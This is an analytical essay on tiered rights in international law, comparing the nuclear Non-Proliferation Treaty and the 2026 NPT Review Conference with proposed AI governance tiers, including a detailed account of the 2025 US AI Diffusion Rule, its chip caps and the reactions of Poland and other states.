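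The ban treaty fully answers the complaint about unequal law, since it gives no state a right that it denies to another. But it has not changed who owns nuclear weapons. Nearly all its parties had already renounced them under the NPT, so in practice the equal rule binds mainly states without them. Its supporters hope that it will gradually stigmatise the bomb, which it could do even without nuclear-armed members. An equal worldwide ban on training more powerful AI models would have less time to work through stigma. If the states with the leading laboratories stayed out, those laboratories would keep training more powerful models while the stigma built up.

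### The 2026 Review Conference

Parties to the NPT normally hold a conference every five years to review it. The eleventh ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022.

The main obstacle to agreement was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, cite diplomats who said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities had been dropped. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February. Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear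 nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward. Russia, China and Iran blocked an attempt to save only its section on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Observers disagree about whether the tiers contributed much to such failures. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes all three to deadlock over a single regional issue. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) argues that the regional clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts.

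The drafting in 2026 gives Elbahtimy's view some support. According to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft no longer included the principle that the NPT's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. It also no longer mentioned a halt in producing fissile material, which India had demanded in 1967. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove commitments to specific action. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that many states without nuclear weapons had been flexible and that it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states.

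However, none of these six is reported to have blocked the text. The have-nots were unhappy with it, but the dispute over Iran prevented its adoption. One determined government can make a consensus conference fail, so three failures in a row are weak evidence of how the other parties regard the treaty.

After the conference closed, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to think they could neglect their own duty to disarm and other states would still keep their non-proliferation promises.

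### Does unfairness make the have-nots less cooperative?

Scholars use the term "linkage hypothesis" for the claim that disarmament by states with nuclear weapons affects restraint by states without them. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) compared the arguments on both sides and the causal steps each requires, but did not test the hypothesis on data. *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, his summary for the Belfer Center, groups those steps under security, bargaining within the treaty, norms, domestic politics and psychology.

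The link could be direct, if a nuclear power's weapons lead another state to build its own, as Indian leaders said China's had. It could also be indirect, if states without nuclear weapons resent the treaty and stop helping to enforce it, which would make cheating easier for others.

Critics of the hypothesis reply that states seek the bomb because of regional rivals and care little whether Washington disarms. Some expect disarmament to do harm, because allies who lose faith in American protection may want their own weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a collection of studies on nuclear policy reports that Bleek and Lorber found support for the idea that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build a bomb. But Knopf's research on such guarantees suggests that allies judge them by their relationship with the United States and pay little attention to the size of its arsenal.

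Knopf thinks fairness is the strongest reason to expect disarmament to affect support for the treaty. States without nuclear weapons are asked to accept new commitments, such as the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, while they believe the nuclear-weapon states have not kept the original bargain. Psychological research shows that unequal treatment can provoke strong emotional reactions, so some governments might withhold cooperation even though they would not want other states to get the bomb. Knopf concludes that a visible commitment to disarmament would probably strengthen support for the treaty, but only modestly. Cutting the number of warheads would matter less than policies that show the nuclear-weapon states do not intend to keep their weapons for ever.

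Knopf infers that some link probably exists because the arguments against one do not hold in every case, but this inference is too quick. Even if regional rivalry fails to explain some decisions, resentment may not explain them either. The psychological findings also may not apply well to treaty policy, where ministries have months to work out what serves their interests.

Brazil's behaviour fits his account better than these doubts suggest. It has kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons, but in its 2008 defence strategy it ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. It has not signed the Additional Protocol. Brazil also has enrichment technology that it wants to protect from outsiders, so fairness may not be its only reason for refusing.

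If resentment works this way, it would damage an AI regime more than it has damaged the NPT. A state can keep the NPT's central promise, which has not changed since 1968, and refuse any new obligations. Limits on AI training would need frequent revision, so an AI regime would repeatedly need the kind of cooperation that Brazil withholds.

### An unequal treaty that nearly everyone joined

Researchers have used statistics to test whether joining the NPT keeps states from seeking the bomb. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, covers thirteen such studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The treaty's effect is hard to measure mainly because states choose whether to join. A government that never wanted nuclear weapons will readily sign, and the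 treaty then appears to have caused restraint that would have happened anyway.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They compared pairs of very similar cases, each case being one country in one year, where one country had joined the treaty and the other had not. They matched the cases on each country's estimated likelihood of ratifying and on other variables. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Researchers can't fully measure how much a government wants the bomb, because governments that want it have good reason to hide that. But according to CSIS, unmeasured differences between the countries would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

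If the estimate is roughly right, a treaty with openly unequal terms can still restrain the states in its lower tier. We cannot learn from the study whether fairer terms would have restrained them more, because all the members had the same tiers, or why some states stayed out. India said it refused to join because the treaty was unfair, and Karp notes that Pakistan made its own compliance depend on India's. The unequal terms may therefore have helped to produce two nuclear-armed states, but only if India meant what it said, and its secret papers of April 1968 leave room for doubt.

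Overall, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people expected. Scheinman (2021) recalls predictions in the 1960s that 20 to 25 states could soon have them, while only nine do today. He credits this partly to the rules of the NPT and partly to other factors, such as American security guarantees. The NPT has 191 parties, and only North Korea has withdrawn. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

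Membership on this scale has not ended the complaint, and some members were once among the loudest critics. According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, Argentina called the NPT "the disarmament of the disarmed". It then joined in 1995 on the terms it had criticised. Karp thinks most parties accept the unfairness as a trade-off that serves their own interests and the world's. Larson argued similarly in 1968 that a state without nuclear weapons gains most from its neighbours' restraint.

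But some parties may belong less willingly. CSIS describes a hypothetical state that wants the bomb but joins because its allies press it to and it fears becoming an outcast. Another might join under one government and regret it under the next, but keep the inspectors because expelling them would reveal its plans. Both would count among the 191 parties, with no reason to admit that they wanted to leave.

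## Does international law allow treaties that give states unequal rights?

International law lets states agree to have different rights, and they often do. A state that reluctantly joins an unequal treaty is still bound by it, unless someone used or threatened force to make it join. Imposing unequal terms on a state that has not agreed to them is harder, but the UN Security Council can do so, and a powerful government can get much the same result by refusing to sell to that state.

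### What sovereign equality requires

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", which Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) explain as the formal equality of all sovereign states. The Charter does not define the phrase, so UN members wrote a definition into the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970. *Sovereign Equality* (Koskenniemi and Kari, 2020) reproduces the text, under which all states are "juridically equal" and have "equal rights and duties" whatever their economic, social or political differences.

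General Assembly declarations do not normally bind states, but this one gained legal weight from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States for backing armed rebels. An American reservation kept the Court from ruling under multilateral treaties such as the Charter, so it applied customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding. *The Right to Development as a guideline for arms control* quotes the Court's reasoning that a state's consent to the declaration may show "acceptance of the validity" of its rules.

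Lawyers usually read "equal rights and duties" as allowing tiers, though the words seem to forbid them. They generally hold that two kinds of equality are binding. Equality before the law means that courts apply the rules impartially, so a treaty claim by Tonga counts for as much as one by the United States. Equal capacity means that every state can hold the same kinds of rights, such as the right to own territory, make treaties and bring claims. Lawyers generally hold that the law does not require equal rights in fact, meaning the same rights at any given moment, because states constantly use their capacity to gain some rights and sign others away.

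If international law required states to have equal rights in fact, much of the post-war order would be unlawful. Votes at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank depend on each member's financial share. Koskenniemi and Kari count weighted voting and the five permanent seats on the Security Council as the main exceptions to formal equality.

The New Republic defended the narrow reading early in the twentieth century, when American jurists proposed to declare all nations equal in law. It objected that no national legal system gives everyone the same rights and duties, since infants have different ones from adults. This comparison helps defenders of a two-tier AI regime less than it seems to, because children grow up and acquire full rights, while states excluded by the NPT's 1967 cutoff never can. Citizens also mostly agree on why children need special rules. Koskenniemi and Kari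 argue that states lack shared values that could justify treating some of them differently, so lawyers fall back on treating every state alike.

Poorer countries tried to get a broader definition into the 1970 declaration. India, Ghana, Mexico and Yugoslavia presented one of the three drafts considered in 1964. The proposals that failed included a right to dispose freely of natural resources and a right to take part equally in international institutions and multilateral treaties. The second right would have helped a state shut out of talks on an AI treaty. States may not have rejected the idea itself, because the drafters sometimes agreed on a principle but not on its wording, as happened with natural resources. But the declaration does not contain the right, so an excluded state cannot cite it as a source.

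*Sovereign equality*, a fact sheet on the UN Watercourses Convention, describes legal equality as "equality of chances", which does not guarantee political or economic equality. By that standard, a fixed list of states with AI privileges would be harder to defend than a test any state could pass. However, the phrase is a scholar's interpretation, and states can still bind themselves to a fixed list if they knowingly accept it.

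### Consent to an unequal treaty

Lawyers have long held that treaties bind states because states consent to them. Talmon (2012), in *General Course Reader*, reprints the classic statement that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will". In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, Germany argued that a treaty duty to keep the Kiel Canal open could not override its rights as a neutral. The Permanent Court of International Justice answered that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise. A have-not that promised not to train frontier models would likewise be exercising its sovereignty, even though the promise would limit its freedom.

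The Nicaragua judges applied the same idea to arms. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was building up its forces excessively. The Court held that no rules limit a state's armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to all states without exception. If judges treated AI training the same way, no state would have to limit or stop it without agreeing to, which would protect the leading states as much as the others.

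A state that trains or hosts a dangerous system still has some duties. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Koskenniemi and Kari think there may be some agreement that such duties of care vary with a state's capacities. If so, a government with giant data centres and skilled regulators would have to do more than one with neither, and a formally equal rule could demand the most from the most capable states.

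Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state outside it without that state's consent. If the United States, China and forty others signed an AI treaty, Brazil could stay out and train whatever models it liked. The members could refuse to sell it chips, subject to their other treaties. They could not lawfully bomb its data centres merely because it ignored their rules, since the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The members could not authorise each other to break that rule.

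Under the Vienna Convention, only a few kinds of pressure invalidate a state's consent to a treaty. Article 51 covers threats against the representative who signs for the state. Article 52 voids a treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. At the Vienna conference, nineteen states from Africa, Asia and Latin America proposed extending Article 52 to economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that states might then challenge almost any hard bargain. The sponsors gave way in return for a separate declaration that condemned such pressure but did not void treaties obtained through it.

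This gap matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a government tells a poorer one to give up training large models or lose access to cloud services and advanced chips. The poorer government may feel it has no choice but to sign, particularly if its banks and hospitals already run on those services, yet its signature would still very probably be valid.

### The doctrine of unequal treaties

In the nineteenth century, Western powers used wars and gunboats to obtain treaties under which their citizens in China, Japan and elsewhere answered to their own consuls rather than to local courts. In the Ottoman Empire such privileges, called capitulations, lasted until the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923. The Soviet government opposed such treaties after the revolution of 1917. Karandashov and Shestakova argue in *The Principle of Equality of States* (2017) that early Soviet practice extended equality to all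 states and helped to end the old test of "civilisation". Soviet and Chinese lawyers later went further and maintained that grossly unequal treaties were void or open to termination.

The Vienna Convention does not include the doctrine. Its drafters chose a narrow rule about how a treaty was made over a broad one about its contents. Critics of the doctrine asked how a court would decide that a treaty was too unequal. States give up different things for different benefits, so a difference in duties cannot be enough to make a treaty invalid. If the test is pressure, Article 52 already covers the worst kinds. China itself recovered most of its lost jurisdiction by negotiation, when Britain and the United States gave up their privileges in 1943.

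Critics of AI tiers might also invoke Article 53, which voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, listed the ban on racial discrimination and apartheid as one such norm. But the ban protects racial groups from domination by another group, so a treaty that sorted states by computing power would not in itself violate it. Sovereign equality is not on the commission's list, though the list is not exhaustive.

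### Legislation by the Security Council

UN members agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to peace, it can therefore bind states that never signed a particular treaty. It used this power in resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials.

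Until 2001 the Security Council had mostly dealt with particular conflicts. That year it passed a resolution on terrorism that set general rules with no end date, and in 2004 it did the same with Resolution 1540. India objected during the 2004 debate that the Council's fifteen members were making law for every state, and said it would not accept duties from treaties it had not signed. The Council partly met this concern by stating that the resolution did not change any state's rights or duties under the NPT. Supporters answered that a new treaty would take years and would not bind the states that stayed out, which might be the most dangerous ones.

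The duties in resolution 1540 are the same for all states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. But any of the five can veto a resolution, so the Council cannot enforce the rules against them. The United States also used its veto in October 1986 to block a resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment, which left even equality before the law of little practical use to Nicaragua.

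Defenders of the veto reply that all UN members accepted it by joining, and *Sovereign and Equal, Unconditionally* emphasises that every member adopted the Charter as a treaty. This is correct in law, but it does not show that members had much choice. At San Francisco in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told smaller states that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and he ripped up a copy to make the point.

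The UN Security Council could probably order all states to keep dangerous AI models from terrorists, since resolution 1540 is a close precedent. Banning training by all but a few states would be a much bigger step. In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, although the NPT protects peaceful nuclear energy. That order addressed a specific concern about one state. It would be harder to claim that a hundred states with no frontier laboratories already threaten the peace, while the two with the most advanced ones do not. Some lawyers would call such a ban an abuse of the Council's powers, but no court has clear authority to annul it. A more immediate obstacle is that either the United States or China could veto it.

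### Refusing to sell

A government can keep its own technology at home without anyone's consent. In the Nicaragua case the Court considered American military action and economic pressure, which included cuts in aid and sugar imports and a full trade embargo. It did not regard the economic measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, because a state need not go on trading with another unless it has promised to.

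The United States had made such a promise in its 1956 treaty of friendship with Nicaragua, and the Court found that the embargo broke it. The treaty allowed measures necessary to protect essential security interests, but the judges decided for themselves whether the embargo was necessary and concluded that it was not.

Members of the World Trade Organization have made wider promises under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which restricts export bans and requires members to treat each other's trade alike. A system that licenses chips freely to one member and refuses them to another therefore needs an exception. Article XXI allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, such as when the trade supplies a military establishment or during an emergency in international relations. The words "it considers" give a government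 more discretion than the Nicaraguan treaty did.

The United States has argued that this discretion is complete. A WTO panel disagreed in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that judges can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has any plausible connection to it, though Russia won on the facts. Controls on chips for a rival's army would probably fit the exception. Limits on chips for a friendly country's hospitals and universities are harder to justify, because the government would have to show that the chips might be diverted or that ordinary commercial computing there was a security matter. The country tiers of the US Diffusion Rule raised this problem because they applied to many states with which the United States had no quarrel.

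A country that objects may still get no remedy. China began a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022. Because the United States blocked new appointments, the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since the end of 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

### Can the have-nots enforce the other side of the bargain?

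Have-nots may accept a lower tier in exchange for promises by the haves, as they did under the NPT, whose Article VI requires negotiations on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but it could not say whether their use would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. The judges agreed unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

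This seemed to go further than the text of Article VI, which mentions only pursuing negotiations. It also partly answered India's complaint that the obligation was imperfect, though an advisory opinion could not supply the sanction India found missing.

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, tested the duty to negotiate by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and would not agree to be sued. India and Pakistan were outside the NPT, so the Marshall Islands claimed that the duty had become customary law.

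The Court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016 without deciding whether anyone had broken the duty. It reasoned that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed, because the three governments could not have known that the islands accused them of a breach. The islands had told a conference in February 2014 that the nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations, but the Court found this statement too general. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases and eight to eight in the British one, where the president's casting vote decided it. Dissenting judges found the test needlessly formal, since the two sides plainly disagreed by the time they argued in court.

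The judgments leave open whether the nuclear-weapon states have kept their promise, and they show how hard it is to get a ruling. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by giving a court automatic jurisdiction over the duties of the haves, with no right to opt out. If the haves refused such a clause, the have-nots would have good reason to doubt the haves' promises.

The have-nots might also suspend their own duties. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this after a serious breach of a treaty that depends on everyone's compliance, and lawyers often cite disarmament treaties as the example. But a state would have to prove the breach, and suspending the NPT would alarm its neighbours, whose restraint it wants to keep. Suspension might therefore harm that state more than the one that committed the breach.

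### Legalised hierarchy

The privileges in these cases may be a regular part of international law rather than exceptions to a rule of equality. The international lawyer Gerry Simpson (2004) argues in *Great powers and outlaw states* that since the early nineteenth century the legal order has proclaimed equality while granting privileges to great powers and placing outlaw states under special regulation. After defeating Napoleon, for instance, the great powers managed Europe's affairs together.

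In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, Simpson repeats his definition of "legalised hegemony": a powerful elite of states holds special constitutional rights and duties, its members treat each other roughly as equals, and lesser powers recognise the elite's superior status as a political fact. The Security Council fits this definition well. The NPT fits it too, since nearly all states without nuclear weapons have ratified the treaty, which gives five states a special position.

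Other states must recognise a great power's privileges for them to be law rather than mere strength. Simpson suggests that one might see the broad, preventive form of pre-emptive self-defence as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony, but he notes that states have not widely accepted it. If the leading AI powers claimed a right to attack a rival laboratory before it became dangerous, they would face the same difficulty. Export tiers also lack this recognition, because the excluded countries have not agreed to them.

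A supporter of AI tiers could use Simpson's history to argue that hierarchy is normal and that an order which ignored power would collapse. Simpson cites an earlier jurist, Pieter Kooijmans, who accepted that the law must endorse some inequalities to work. The League of Nations, which the United States never joined, is a warning against ignoring power. But the history shows only that great powers often get privileges, not that any particular privilege is necessary. States can also recognise another state's superior power without thinking it deserved. Simpson quotes the German jurist Heinrich Triepel, for whom hegemony occurs when oppression has turned into "joyful subordination", but few speeches by states without nuclear weapons at NPT conferences express that attitude.

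### The rights to development and to science

Some lawyers argue that human rights give poorer countries a claim to AI regardless of trade or arms rules. In 1986 the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions and the United States voting against. It declares that every person and all peoples have a right to take part in and enjoy development, and that states have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. A ban on training frontier models might be such an obstacle if AI becomes as important to growth as electricity.

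Critics usually reply that the declaration on the right to development is not a treaty and that its duties are too vague to enforce. Supporters can answer that the judges in the Nicaragua case treated another declaration, adopted in 1970, as evidence of binding law. But no state voted against the 1970 declaration, and it mostly restated the UN Charter, whereas several rich countries never accepted that the right to development creates duties for them. International judges have also been reluctant to let poverty alter legal rights. In a 1982 seabed dispute between Tunisia and Libya, the International Court of Justice observed that a poor country might become rich tomorrow, for instance by discovering a valuable resource.

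The right to science has a firmer basis because it is in a binding treaty. Under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) of 1966, everyone has a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Article 2(1) requires each party to work towards the covenant's rights step by step, including through international assistance and cooperation. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, conclude that closing the AI divide is a legal duty, not charity. They would judge an arrangement by who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether it builds the capacity of poorer states.

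This argument has several problems. The United States has signed the covenant but not ratified it, so the country with the most advanced AI companies is not bound by it. The right also belongs to people, whose own governments have the main duty to fulfil it. Rich governments generally deny that Article 2(1) obliges them to give specific help to any particular state. Effoduh and colleagues themselves complain that existing work does not specify what mechanisms would put such obligations into practice.

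Even a court that accepted their argument might not find a right to develop frontier models, because a country's patients can benefit from an AI system that designs drugs even if the country didn't train it. The UN committee that monitors the covenant reads Article 15 as also protecting participation in science, which helps researchers in have-not states. But the covenant permits legal limits that promote the general welfare, and preventing a catastrophe would be a strong reason for such a limit. Have-nots therefore have a better legal case for access to the benefits of AI, and for a chance to take part in safe research, than for freedom from all limits on training.

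### What a legal tier would still have to justify

No binding agreement yet gives some states the right to train frontier AI and denies it to others. Chesterman describes the international response to AI as overwhelmingly non-binding, so the legal questions remain partly hypothetical. Under current law, states could very probably create such tiers, even permanent ones, through a treaty they joined without threats of force. A Security Council resolution banning most states from training frontier AI would be open to serious challenge, and so would export tiers covering friendly countries. Using force against a state outside the treaty just for training a large model would be unlawful.

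Lawyers ask whether a state consented, but the fairness of a bargain also depends on what would have happened to the state if it had refused. A state without advanced AI that signs because its neighbours will be safer has a reason to think it should obey the treaty. A state that signs to keep its hospitals' computers running may have no such reason, yet both signatures are equally valid in law. The states that benefit from unequal treaties also helped write the law that makes them valid. Western governments resisted a rule that would have made economic coercion a ground for voiding a treaty, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council can block any change to their veto power.

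South Africa's parliament passed the apartheid laws and its courts applied them, but few people other than the government's supporters thought that this gave black South Africans a duty to obey. Likewise, a treaty that gives states unequal rights needs a justification beyond their signatures, such as the harm it prevents or what the states with greater rights give up in return.

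## Why did the country tiers of the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule cause a backlash?

No other country had to agree to the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to start complying. The episode is still the best evidence of how governments react when another government ranks them for access to AI. Some of the angriest reactions came from American allies.

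### What the rule said

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement according to where the buyer had its headquarters. The top tier included the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy almost without limit, but a Polish company's subsidiary in Germany could not, because the location of its parent's headquarters also counted.

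The arms-embargoed countries and Macau were at the other end, and BIS would normally refuse their applications. Brookings counts about 150 countries in between, for which BIS would normally grant licences until the country reached a cap and refuse them after that.

BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Each middle-tier country, whatever its size, could install up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. Its government could up to double the cap by giving assurances to Washington. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these deals would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with America's.

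A single buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small.

Companies could exceed the country caps if BIS approved them as verified users. BIS offered "universal" status to companies based in the top tier, which could then build data centres in middle-tier countries. They could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of those countries and 25% across all of them, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home. Companies from anywhere except the embargoed group could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time and had a limit that rose each quarter. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) reports that BIS set this limit about twelve months, or one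 chip generation, behind the computing power it thought training the most advanced models would need. Even the most trusted companies in the middle tier would therefore have been about a year behind.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse if the recipient was based outside the top tier. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best of these. But it claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. A company in Bangalore that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send it to a customer in Singapore, and would probably not have got it. Gibson Dunn called the scope of this claim "breathtaking"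 and doubted that BIS could enforce it.

### What the cap meant in chips

The H100, a leading Nvidia chip when officials drafted the rule, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,980 by 8 gives roughly 15,800 TPP per chip, so the limit of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s. Dividing the other limits by 15,800 converts them to chips in the same way.

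| Limit | TPP | H100 chips, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country with government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One national verified user in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Colossus, the data centre Elon Musk's xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, started with about 100,000 H100 chips. A middle-tier country's three-year cap would have allowed it about half that many. BIS set the cap by processing power rather than number of chips, so a country that bought newer, faster chips would have reached its cap with fewer of them.

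The cap of 50,000 chips was high for ordinary commercial use. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, note that most data centres hold far fewer, but they expected India to reach its cap quickly. The cap was the same for every country, so it allowed India about one chip for every 28,000 people and Iceland one for every eight.

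According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), verified users' chips did not count against a country's cap, so a country could host much more than its cap if those users built there. The White House estimated that a universal verified user could place hundreds of thousands of chips in one middle-tier country. But those chips would have belonged to a company from the top tier, most likely an American cloud provider. A local company seeking the same scale had to give BIS a list of its customers and show that it did not depend on advanced Chinese chips. Neither kind of verified user could train the most advanced closed models in a middle-tier country without BIS's permission. The White House said it wanted to keep "frontier training at home", so the middle tier could use plenty of AI but would have had trouble building the most advanced models.

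### Who complained

The European Commission objected on the day BIS published the rule. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although all 27 share a single market. Gibson Dunn lists one member, Cyprus, in the embargoed group.

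Polish leaders objected more bluntly. *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (Small Wars Journal, 27 March 2025) collects their statements from the ten weeks after the rule came out. President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland had ended up in a "second basket" of countries that Washington did not consider its most trusted. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister, called the decision incomprehensible and wanted the United States to treat all EU countries equally. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, worried that public buyers could not know what they would be able to order, because the tiers were only tentatively set until 2027 and a new administration might change them.

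India and Israel also complained about being left out of the top tier, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who name Portugal and Switzerland among the other important partners missing from it. Under older American export rules, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and, since 2018, India belonged to a group that qualified for easier terms on many sensitive goods. BIS did not use that grouping for AI chips, so these governments had reason to see the middle tier as a demotion.

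China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised to protect China's interests. The rule hardly changed what Chinese companies could buy directly, because older controls already blocked those purchases. But it made it harder for them to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries or rent computing power abroad.

China objected to having controls at all, but most of the other governments wanted a better tier. Gawkowski asked for equal treatment among EU members, but not between Poland and countries outside the EU, such as Nigeria. These governments' position is closer to India's in 1998, when Singh wanted India to join the nuclear club, than to India's in 1967, when Trivedi demanded that every country stop making bombs.

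### Rank and supply in Poland

Poland was reportedly using less than a tenth of its cap, so its leaders were not complaining about an immediate shortage. They seem to have objected to Poland's lower rank as well as to the limit on supply. Poland was one of the biggest buyers of American weapons, including 32 F-35 fighter jets, yet it now faced a limit on computer chips that Spain did not.

Although most of the cap was unused in early 2025, it could still have mattered later. Demand for AI chips was growing fast, and a single large project could have used up the whole allowance. Standerski's worry about planning was therefore reasonable.

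The article in Small Wars Journal is the fullest account of the Polish reaction, but its evidence is limited to seven public statements, which Ian Murphy, an American analyst of China, and Marceli Hązła, a Polish doctoral candidate in economics, selected and translated into English. They did not survey anyone or compare Poland with another country in the same tier. They conclude that many Polish policymakers and commentators took the tiers as a sign that Washington cared less about Poland, and they blame how the Biden administration communicated the system. Seven complaints cannot show how many Poles felt this way. Murphy and Hązła expect Poland to keep buying American arms and hosting American troops, so the harm they describe is to trust and has not yet reached policy.

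Some of their evidence also suggests that communication was not the cause. Piotr Sankowski, a professor at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that "yellow countries", those in the middle tier on the map, "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". He had understood the rule quite well, and a politer announcement would not have changed its quota on processors. Jarosław Królewski, who runs the Polish AI company Synerise, suggested that the rule might be the greatest betrayal by allies since the Second World War. This was an extraordinary accusation in Poland, which came under Soviet domination at the end of that war.

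### The case for the rule

Smuggling was one of the main reasons for a worldwide system. In 2023 the Biden administration extended its chip controls to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared chips were reaching China through them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia, and they expected it to move again if Washington added controls there. A worldwide licence requirement leaves smugglers fewer countries to route chips through without a licence. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also describes diversion through third countries as one of the problems the rule tried to solve.

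Officials also worried about the models themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) opens by warning that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. Thieves can copy a model's weights in moments and send them anywhere, which is a reason to keep the weights in a few well-guarded places.

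These arguments support some controls outside China, but they don't explain the list of 18 countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who thought the rule's basic structure made sense, judged that Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel posed little risk of smuggling or misuse. If they were right, the rule gave up goodwill in these countries for very little security.

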